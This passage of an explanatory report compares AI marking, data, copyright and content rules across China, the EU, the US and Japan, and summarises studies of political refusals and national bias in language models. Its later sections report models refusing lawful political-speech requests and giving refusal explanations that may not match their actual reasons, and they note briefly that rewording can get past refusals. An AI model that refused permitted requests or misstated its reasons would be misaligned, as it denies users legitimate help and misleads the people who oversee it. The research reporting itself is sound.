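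| Legal force | Mandatory since September 2025 | Marking is mandatory, but the code of practice with the details is voluntary | Voluntary |
| Visible label | Text at the edge or corner, at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side | Required for deepfakes | None |
| Hidden metadata | A field named "AIGC", with the provider's name or code and a unique number | Under the code, a signed record that the content is AI-generated | A signed manifest |
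| Invisible watermark | Optional | Expected under the code | Optional |

The EU's rule that AI-generated content must be marked has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The AI Act does not specify a marking technique. The code combines several because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, no single technique yet meets the legal requirement.

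A company can meet most of these requirements in the same file. Suppose the image is 1,024 pixels wide and 768 high. The company first prints "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in a corner, at least 39 pixels high, since 5% of 768 is 38.4. It then adds an invisible watermark to the pixels and writes the AIGC field into the metadata. China uses XMP, an existing international format, for this metadata, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*. The company signs the C2PA manifest last because the manifest contains a hash, a number computed from the file's contents, and almost any later change to the file would change that number.

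The company does need all of these marks. China does not require a signature on its hidden label, so the AIGC field alone falls short of the European code. A C2PA manifest alone fails in China because it lacks the AIGC field. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, concludes that only C2PA currently fits the European description of signed metadata, though the code never names it. (IPTC has a stake in this, since C2PA uses its vocabulary for identifying AI-generated images.)

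The difference users will notice is the visible label. An AI-generated picture of a dragon needs a label in China but not in Europe, where the duty covers only images that people could mistake for real. Europe does not forbid the Chinese label, so the company could put it on every image. It will more likely add the label only for users in China, because customers elsewhere would dislike it.

Conflicts arise later, when a Chinese platform publishes the image and records its own name and number in the AIGC field. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* notes that the label keeps only the most recent platform's details. Changing the field after signing makes the C2PA check fail, unless the original signer left that field out of the hash or the platform signs a new manifest.

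A second conflict can arise if another AI service edits the image. The Chinese standard allows only one hidden label per file, whereas companies that sign the European code promise to keep existing marks where feasible. The editing service would break that promise if it replaced the old label with its own, but keeping both labels would violate the Chinese standard. Copying the old label into the C2PA manifest would probably satisfy both the code and the standard, since the manifest can hold an image's whole history.

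These problems are tedious, but a competent engineer could solve them in a few weeks. Ordinary use does more damage to the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots and most uploads remove C2PA manifests entirely.

### What older technologies suggest

Faveri and colleagues compared four earlier attempts at interoperability to help determine whether such gaps close over time. For each attempt, their study for CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, examined why people wanted interoperability, the political and commercial climate, what governments and engineers did, and what resulted.

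In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres. But laboratories measured particles differently and reached opposite conclusions about identical materials, until an EU project called NanoDefine tested the methods and agreed on common ones. INSPIRE, an EU law of 2007, required countries to publish maps and environmental data in shared formats. It opened up most of the data, but its rigid specifications became outdated and some states kept two parallel systems. The telegraph convention of 1865 joined the networks of twenty countries until the First World War, when Britain cut Germany's cables. The Internet Protocol, which engineers improved as they used it, beat a more formal European-backed rival called OSI.

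Faveri and colleagues recommend writing rules that can change, agreeing on definitions and measurements early, building in ways to check compliance rather than relying on trust, and having engineers and regulators work together. They acknowledge that their cases are European and North American, that they compressed long histories, and that others might interpret them differently.

The cases best support the lesson about measurement, since NanoDefine shows that a shared legal definition is useless if laboratories cannot apply it consistently. They provide much less evidence about rival powers. NanoDefine and INSPIRE both operated under the EU, and no comparable authority governs the United States and China. The telegraph case did involve rival states, but their cooperation collapsed when they went to war.

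The study, which Google's charitable arm funded, was also too pessimistic about companies. It concluded that open standards for connecting AI systems were unlikely to emerge without government help, because the leading firms would protect their own closed systems. A month later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were funding a shared organization to host MCP. China's official agent standards could fail as OSI did, because they face a rival that developers already use. But American government purchasing helped the Internet Protocol beat OSI, and China could use its own purchasing in the same way.

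### Can a shared format bridge different laws?

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that every AI system carry a "risk manifest", a machine-readable file with standard fields for the system's purpose, data, bias, energy use and known failures. Laws would still define what is acceptable, and the standard would specify how a company demonstrates it.

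Their example is a hospital triage tool with a disparate-impact ratio of 0.87, which means roughly that one group gets a favourable result 87% as often as another. A country that required at least 0.8 would approve the tool and one that required 0.9 would reject it, but the developer would need to measure the ratio only once. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, as a precedent. It spread without a treaty because the US government began to demand it from suppliers.

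Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that the manifest's digital signature proves that nobody altered a figure, but not that the developer tested honestly, so independent auditors would have to repeat the tests. They also answer the objections that standards lag behind technology and that standards favour large firms, but they do not directly answer a third, that some legal differences are differences of values.

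The proposal works well where countries measure the same thing but set different thresholds, and less well where they disagree about what to measure. One country might define fairness as equal error rates across groups and another as equal rates of favourable results. If the underlying condition is more common in one group, a useful system generally cannot meet both definitions. Wasi and colleagues would have the developer report each measure with its definition. This would give both regulators the information they need, but the developer may still have to build two products.

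A common format cannot help much where governments want opposite things. Faveri and colleagues note that Chinese regulation is meant to align AI with national security and the government's values. A manifest could state how often a model declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, but Beijing would want that figure near 100% and most European customers near zero, so no single model can satisfy both.

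The roles of laws and standards also overlap, because writing a standard can involve partly political decisions. Whoever writes a standard for assessing risks to fundamental rights has to decide which risks count and how much evidence is enough. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has dealt with one about the transparency of AI standard-writing and the range of experts on the European committee. A global committee would face the same complaint from many more countries.

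No regulator has yet tried the design that Wasi and colleagues propose. It would probably help most between places whose laws have similar aims, such as the EU and South Korea. Between the EU and China, it could make compliance cheaper, but companies would still have to sell different products in the two markets.

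## How do differing data and copyright rules divide AI systems?

Data law affects an AI system at three points. A developer collects text, images and records for training, which raises questions of copyright and privacy. Users then send the finished model new information, some of it personal, which has to travel to wherever the model runs. The system's operator also keeps logs of their questions and its answers, which often contain personal data too. The table compares the rules in four places in late 2026, using patient records as the example of personal data.

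| | EU | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying published works for training | Allowed unless the owner opts out | No specific exception, and developers must respect copyright | Courts decide case by case | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner |
| Training on patient records | Consent or another narrow ground | Consent in most cases | Permission, or removal of identifying details | Consent, or anonymised data |
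| Sending patient records abroad | Free to approved countries, with safeguards elsewhere | Hospitals must store them at home, and exports need a contract, certificate or state assessment | Mostly free, but restricted in bulk to China, Russia and some others | With consent, or to approved countries and equally protective recipients |
| Keeping logs | At least six months for high-risk AI, once those rules start | At least six months for network logs | Hospitals must record activity in systems that hold patient data | Official guidelines for hospitals |

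### Copying for training

Training a model requires copying a very large number of works, most of them under copyright. Several countries have an exception for text and data mining, which EU law defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. The EU's exception dates from 2019, before chatbots were popular, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it covers training them.

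The EU's highest court is hearing its first case on generative AI, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. In November Advocate General Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, gave his recommendation. He thinks a copyright exception generally permits training, according to the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). *EuGH-Gutachten* (KIberblick, 2026), from a German site for IT professionals, lists two limits. Developers may not take works from pirate sites or break technical locks, and they must respect an owner's machine-readable refusal, for example in robots.txt, the file that gives a website's instructions to automated visitors. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he calls his views on training provisional because nothing suggests that Google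 trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The judges often follow such advice but don't have to, and they have not yet ruled.

Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles live to answer a question. Such a chatbot could infringe a publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still use the bare facts. If the court agrees, European law will constrain what Gemini retrieves and writes more than what Google trained it on.

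Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its copyright law has let anyone, including companies, copy works for data analysis as long as the copying does not unreasonably harm the owners, who have no right to opt out. The United States has no specific rule and relies on "fair use", a general defence that judges apply case by case. In 2025 two federal judges in California accepted this defence for training on books, but one of them refused to extend it to a permanent library of pirated copies. China has no exception for data mining, and its 2023 rules on public generative AI services require developers to use lawful sources and respect intellectual property.

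Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, argues that every such regime trades easier access for developers against direct benefit for owners. He considers the European opt-out a reasonable compromise if owners can express it in a standard format, and notes that copyright still applies to what a model produces. Meta, which would gain from easier access, paid for the research.

These differences seldom produce separate models, because copyright is territorial and a developer can train in a country that allows it. The EU has tried to close that gap through its AI Act, which requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs. According to the preamble, this applies wherever the model was trained. A developer is unlikely to pay for two training runs to comply, and will more likely apply the opt-outs to its only run, which would change the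 model for users everywhere. Copyright owners will find it hard to check compliance, though, because developers have to publish only a summary of their training data.

### Personal data and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. AI developers often claim a "legitimate interest", which means weighing their own interest against the interests of the people whose data they use. Lawyers disagree about how much this basis covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the question in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

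The part that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules is already in force, but the part on data is not yet law. A May draft from the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the legitimate-interest clause for AI, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The position that ministers agreed on 21 October restored it. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The final negotiations can begin only after that.

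KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council wants to let developers train and run AI on personal data without consent if they pass the balancing test, though people would keep a right to object. Training sets could contain health data and other sensitive material only by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in answers or reaching third parties. This last requirement could be hard for publishers of open weights to meet, since they cannot control what others extract from the model.

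The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council refused, and White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed the change. But a new article on pseudonymised data would restore part of it. If a hospital replaced its patients' names with codes, kept the key and gave the records to a developer who could not identify the patients, the records would no longer count as personal data for the developer. They would become personal data again if the developer passed them to somebody who could identify the patients, and a contractor working on the hospital's behalf would remain subject to the GDPR throughout.

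In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the Council's position "digital expropriation". The phrase is campaign language, but the change would still loosen the rules, at least for developers who now hesitate to rely on a disputed legal ground.

China's training rules cover content as well as privacy. Developers of public chatbots need consent or another legal ground to use personal data. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidance telling them to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, a category that includes political content. The United States has a health-privacy law, HIPAA, but no general federal privacy law, and about 20 states have general privacy laws. Japan requires consent to collect a person's medical history, with some exceptions, and its privacy regulator proposed in 2025 to relax consent rules for data used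 only to produce statistics or develop AI.

### Sending records across a border

Personal data can move freely from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, including Japan, the UK and Switzerland, and to American companies that have joined a special framework. Transfers to other recipients need safeguards such as standard contract clauses, according to *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026), a brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute.

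China's controls on data exports depend on the quantity and sensitivity of the data. A company that has sent abroad the sensitive data of 10,000 or more people since 1 January of the current year must pass a government security assessment, while smaller exports of such data usually need a standard contract or a certificate. Exports of "important data", which the state defines by its value to national security and the economy, always need the assessment.

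The 2025 US rule on bulk sensitive data applies only to transfers to "countries of concern", including China, Russia and Iran. Bulk means data on more than 10,000 Americans within twelve months for health records, and more than 100 for human genomes. The rule still covers records that have been encrypted or stripped of names. It bans selling such data to buyers in those countries, and it allows contracts that give a Chinese supplier or employee access to health records only under strict security requirements.

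Foreign governments may still be able to obtain data that a country stores at home. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. According to the Policy Center for the New South, China's intelligence law likewise covers data on Chinese organisations and citizens wherever it is stored. Such laws encourage governments to prefer domestic suppliers as well as domestic storage. Tanner and colleagues observe that other countries have copied European and Chinese local-storage rules.

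### One hospital assistant in four countries

Suppose a French company sells an AI assistant that reads a patient's record, answers doctors' questions and drafts letters. The company adapted an open-weight model for medicine, and its customers are hospitals in Lyon, Osaka, Tampa and Chengdu.

The Lyon hospital's records can simply stay in the EU. Japanese privacy law treats the EU as offering equivalent protection, so in principle the same servers could handle Osaka's records too. But under official guidelines for Japanese hospitals, the equipment that holds their records should be subject to Japanese law, so the Osaka hospital will probably insist on servers in Japan. American federal law would let Tampa send its records to France, but Florida requires health-care providers that use certified electronic records to keep them in the United States or Canada. Because Florida's rule concerns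 storage, it might not apply to a French server that answered a question without storing any data, but it would apply to a log of the conversation.

The company has the least choice in Chengdu. Since 2014, Chinese health rules have barred hospitals from storing patient information on servers abroad, so the company must install a copy of the model in China, perhaps on Huawei chips, which would require software work. If patients as well as doctors can use the assistant, the rules for public chatbots, including their limits on political content, are likely to apply too.

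The company therefore needs four sets of servers, record stores and logs. It can use the same logging software everywhere and adjust the retention period for each place. China requires logs to be kept for at least six months, as will the EU once its high-risk rules start, but the GDPR also forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The company also needs different reference material in each place, because doctors in Osaka and Tampa follow different guidelines and prescribe from different lists of drugs.

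Support staff are harder to share across countries than software. The company's American subsidiary could not simply let an engineer in Chengdu read Tampa's logs, because a large hospital soon passes the 10,000-patient threshold for US restrictions. If engineers in Lyon opened Chengdu's logs, China's data export rules would apply. The developers in France may therefore have to use invented patient records to reproduce a mistake the assistant makes in Chengdu.

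The model's weights, the application's code and most of the tests can stay the same. If the company wants to learn from local cases, it can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each hospital's records without changing the main model. Patients in all four cities would then have largely the same assistant, run by four separate operations.

### Why weights travel more easily than records

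Data rules divide AI services more than models. The main reason is that a company trains a model only a few times and can choose where to do it, but it must serve patients where they are, using records that local law protects. Another reason is that privacy rules apply to information about identifiable people, while a model's weights mostly reflect patterns across millions of documents. A developer can therefore usually export the weights without exporting anyone's record.

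With federated learning, a company can train a model on hospital records it never receives. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The company averages these changes and sends the updated model to every hospital.

This is legal only if the weights do not reveal the records. Models memorise some of their training data, and a determined user can sometimes extract it. The EU's data protection authorities therefore advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The American bulk-data rule gives the example of a chatbot trained on Americans' health records that can reproduce them when asked. Selling access to the chatbot in China is illegal if the seller knew or should have known it could do this, even if nobody sends the records themselves.

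Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training material. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator trained abroad and brought into Britain was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the images it was trained on. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce almost word for word. If other courts follow Munich, some model weights could become illegal to import, and copyright would begin to affect which models, as well as which services, are available in each country. A developer could avoid much of this risk by training its models to memorise less.

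### Would separate data produce hostile AI?

A brief from the Policy Center for the New South warns that data laws could cause a deeper division. Because these laws have different aims, such as privacy in the EU and control of information in China, they could over time produce different and even contradictory bodies of data, and models trained on them would give conflicting answers. As officials, businesses and the public came to rely on those answers, each country's AI would reinforce that country's suspicion of other countries, and conflicts would become harder to resolve. The brief calls the result "antagonistic AI".

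The brief's evidence is mostly about the laws, which differ, and Chinese censorship changes what people in China can publish and read. But the brief includes no measurements of AI models, and its claims about them are limited to what "could" happen.

Differences in law are weaker evidence of differences in training data than they appear, because privacy rules and censorship have different effects. The GDPR may keep a French patient's medical file out of a training set, but this does not make the remaining text more hostile to China or America. India's health programme has linked 780 million medical records. A model trained on them might diagnose Indian patients better than foreign ones, which would matter a good deal in medicine but have very little effect on diplomacy.

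Censorship could have the effect that the brief describes, but developers in China can also train models on the public web in English and other languages. Under the 2024 Chinese guidance, developers who use foreign sources should combine them with domestic ones. Distillation also brings in the answers of American models. State media in the training data can still shift a model's answers, an effect researchers have measured. But developers can also produce national differences through post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, so these differences could remain even if every barrier to data were removed.

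No direct evidence supports the last step, from conflicting answers to greater hostility between states. That step also requires people to consult only their own country's models, which is plausible in China, where the state blocks many foreign services, but much less so in Europe or Japan. In smaller countries, strict data rules could even make people more dependent on foreigners rather than more hostile to them. Biga argues that a country whose copyright law prevents it from digitising its archives loses the chance to build models that reflect its own culture. Its citizens would then use American or Chinese models.

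## Do models from different countries behave differently?

A government that wants particular answers from AI models can regulate the companies that develop them. China does this for every chatbot open to its public, and the United States does it for the language models its own agencies buy.

### Rules about what a model may answer

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, encourages separatism or harms the nation's image. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed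 this filing in 2024. The regulator also audits companies after launch and can fine them or shut them down.

The 2024 guidance that tells developers which training sources to reject also sets a test for compliance with the duty. A developer compiles one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a model that refused everything political would fail.

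The American rule is an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. It lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means putting accuracy first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to exclude. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, but a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to sell everyone the compliant model than to maintain two versions.

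The Chinese measures are also limited, since they exempt services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could lawfully give foreigners a less restricted model. Only tests can show whether the models that Chinese developers offer abroad have the same restrictions.

### Chinese models on Chinese politics

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, collected 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch's reports about China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put each question up to 100 times to four Chinese models and to five versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than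 3% of the time.

Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Such an answer could come from censorship or from ordinary gaps in what the model had learned. The Chinese models Baichuan and ChatGLM made complete errors no more often than the American models did.

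A model that was simply weak or timid would refuse all sorts of questions, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, such as regulations and historical events that Chinese media discuss openly. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller there. When they repeated the questions in English, the Chinese models refused a little less often, but the language made far less difference than the model did, so Chinese-language training text cannot be the whole explanation. A model that refuses often on forbidden topics and rarely on permitted ones would score well on the two question banks.

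These questions all concerned China, so they could not show whether the models avoid politics in general or only politics at home. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, using 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of requests that each group of models refused in English.

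| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American: two GPTs, Claude, Gemini | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, supplied a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. For Chinese cities, it withheld the plan and pointed the user to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the difference. But the American models also treated Chinese cities differently, and their 23-point gap makes it unlikely that Chinese rules explain all of the Chinese models' 62-point gap. Organising a petition is riskier in Beijing than in Toronto, so a model from any country might be less likely to help with one there.

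The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would bring people together (60%) than when it only expressed an opinion (33%). This held even for requests that supported the government, where refusals rose from 24% for opinions to 54% for gatherings. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors had the same priority, leaving much criticism online but removing posts that could gather a crowd. The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Yet about 95% of the time, three of the four models correctly labelled such criticism as harmless to public order, in the sense that it mobilised nobody.

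On politics more broadly, Liu and colleagues found no reliable national difference. They compared harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, with equally harmful non-political ones. The gap in reluctance between the Chinese models and the other models was 18 points wider on the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four would produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. They also found that many refused requests succeed when reworded, so refusal rates reflect what ordinary users encounter and understate what persistent users can obtain.

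### Refusals by American models

Some American models also decline to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and critical poems about governments and their leaders. *An Export We Don't Want* explains that the Board chose five countries that criminalise criticism of the authorities and enforce those laws, and five that don't. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports an average refusal rate of 34% for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply.

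The averages hide large differences between models. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five against Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused no flyer or poem about anyone, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five flyers about Xi. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* lists two American models, Claude and Llama, with China's DeepSeek among those that produced most of the gap, so the divide is not national.

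DeepSeek refused even though the Board reached every model through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on machines in the United States. At least part of the restriction therefore seems to be in the model's weights and to apply wherever the model runs. Such restrictions are not permanent, though, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that China censors.

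The explanations models sometimes give for their refusals are poor evidence of why they refused. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Other models claimed a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised Trump or King Charles III without mentioning it. The Board warns that these explanations may not describe what happened inside the model. It could not tell whether the difference in how models treated leaders came from training data, deliberate restrictions or an unintended effect of safety training.

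A broader study of older models found that some refused most often when asked to describe people from their developer's country. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 156,000 descriptions of 2,371 political figures by 14 models from 2024. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when the person was Chinese, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when the person was Russian. Google's Gemini, with its normal safety filters, refused most often when the person was from the United States or another rich country. Many of the other models showed no such pattern.

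Noels and colleagues also counted omissions, which a user is less likely to notice. They treated a fact as missing if a model left it out but at least 80% of the models mentioned it. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese politicians but often left out such facts. The measure is biased toward facts that Western models mention, because most of the models compared were Western. In the analysis of crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold for only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures.

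### Whose side a model takes

A model can answer every question and still favour one country. For *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) wrote 79 short descriptions of disputes between two unnamed countries. In one, a military aircraft strays across a border and the other country shoots it down. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked models which side had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The main results use the 31 disputes on which models usually answered the two questions consistently.

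To find out when a preference arises, researchers tested seven small open-weight models before and after post-training. They measured each model's attitude to China in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it would side with China. Zero is neutral, +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Alibaba's Qwen scored −0.15 before post-training and +2.91 afterwards. Models from Zhipu and Baichuan also moved towards China, but by less. The three Western models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, moved away from it. Yi, from 01.AI, was the only Chinese model to move away from China, and it did so only slightly.

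Bladon and Bent count this as six of seven models shifting towards the developer's country or region. For the Western models, a shift towards home means only a shift against China. Mistral's finished model disfavoured France in English, with a score of −1.46, and favoured it only when the researchers asked in French. Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about one time in eight. A test that also considers the size of the shifts gives stronger support (p = 0.032), but much of that size comes from Qwen, the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. When the researchers let Qwen reason for a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China only about half the time.

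The study is more persuasive about when the preference appears in training than about whether a model's nationality explains it. Qwen's base and finished models were trained on the same initial data, but only the finished model showed a strong preference, so post-training either created the preference or revealed it. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a multiple-choice question may not reveal what a base model has learned.

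A larger study found that American and Chinese models shared a geopolitical bias. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests that would change who holds power, such as helping the user win a licence that a competitor now has. Each request gave the user and the other party different nationalities, which were then swapped. The models were somewhat more willing to help a user from China or a country aligned with it weaken someone from the US or an allied country than to help with the reverse. The study detected no difference in this bias between the American and Chinese models.

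This bias is small, and much smaller than the differences between models. Swapping the nationalities changed the average refusal rate by no more than 1.7 percentage points, whereas individual models' refusal rates for these requests ranged from 1% to 35%. The Chinese models refused more often overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

### Two experiments with the same four developers

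Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, ran two experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek whose results at first seem to contradict each other. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports the first, in which each model voted on 5,555 resolutions that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted without unanimity since 1946. The prompt told the model to judge the text on its content and not to represent any country. GPT-5 supported 97% of the resolutions, Gemini 89%, Claude 78% and DeepSeek 38%.

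One way to compare a model with a country is to count agreement. Chupilkin scored opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, and calculated

*S* = 1 − Σ(*m* − *c*)² / (4*N*)

where *m* and *c* are the model's and the country's votes on each of *N* resolutions. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete opposition gives 0. This score rewards any model that says yes a lot, because most countries do too. The second method, which political scientists use to compare governments, places every voter on a line and estimates how well each resolution separates the voters at its two ends. A text that almost everyone supports reveals little about a voter's position and gets little weight.

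On that line, for the years since 2001, all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. On simple agreement, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closest to China. DeepSeek agreed with China least of all, because it opposed 45% of the resolutions and China supported 85%. No model was closest to its developer's government by either method.

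The models' differences with Washington reflect the content of UN resolutions more than hostility to America. The United States often votes against resolutions with attractive aims because it objects to their provisions on trade, money or international law. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2 with the United States against. They may simply be endorsing the principles in the text. Chupilkin used a single English prompt and collected one answer per resolution, so different wording might change the models' answers.

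In its second experiment, *Geopolitical alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked the models to rate two mundane but useful proposals, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. Only the supporter's name changed. The table shows average approval out of 100, first when the model gave only a number and then when it also had to give a short reason.

| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
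|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81, then 82 | 79, then 83 | 67, then 70 | 63, then 66 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72, then 72 | 72, then 72 | 55, then 54 | 57, then 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85, then 85 | 83, then 81 | 50, then 69 | 36, then 52 |
| DeepSeek | 85, then 75 | 84, then 75 | 85, then 62 | 81, then 48 |

The three American models that had voted most like Russia and China gave proposals lower scores when either country supported them. They accepted the principles in UN texts but treated the name of a rival state as a warning about surveillance or hidden motives. DeepSeek also marked down Chinese and Russian support when it had to explain its answers, and it gave reasons similar to those of the American models. Without that requirement, it had seemed to be an exception that favored its home country. Each combination of proposal and supporter was run only ten times, so the exact scores could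 change in a larger trial, but the 27-point gap between American and Russian support is hard to attribute to chance.

### The language of the question

The same model can also give different answers in different languages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces one reason to training data. It found that 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training, contained passages matching articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was 1.6% of the collection's Chinese-language part, but the share reached 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions. Other sites had copied the text, and only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of it by blocking official sources.

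Companies do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in finished models. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly. They then trained a small Llama model on additional articles. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer to whether China is an autocracy changed from yes to no.

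The influence is strongest in the language of the state media. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. Across 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of a language, GPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free. Beijing and other governments can thus affect models they have no power to regulate, though Waight and colleagues think most of this influence has so far been unintended.

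Their account and Bladon and Bent's conclusion that national bias comes from post-training can both be right. All seven of Bladon and Bent's base models leaned more towards China when the question was in Chinese, though usually only slightly, which fits an influence from the training data. Post-training then produced larger and less uniform changes. Five of the seven finished models moved towards China when the question was in Chinese and two moved away, a split that could easily be due to chance.

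Language also changes how a model refuses. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese models' extra reluctance about China fell from 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese, partly because they deflected more in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. These deflections made up 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only outright refusals would therefore make the models look much more helpful in Chinese than they were.

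No language consistently gets the freest answers. Martorell and colleagues tested requests in eight languages and found that individual models answered much more freely in some languages than in others, but those languages differed from model to model, so the effects largely cancelled out on average. In Noels and colleagues' older sample, the Russian models refused most often in Russian, Claude and GPT in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek in Arabic.

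### Why the results differ, and what remains unknown about cause

Chinese and American models differ most when the subject is Chinese politics. Bladon and Bent deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and Martorell and colleagues asked about power in invented situations, so their weaker or absent national patterns are compatible with the strong one Pan and Xu found. Chinese developers have a legal reason to control answers about the Communist Party and much less reason to care whether a model sides with Indonesia or Canada in an imaginary border dispute.

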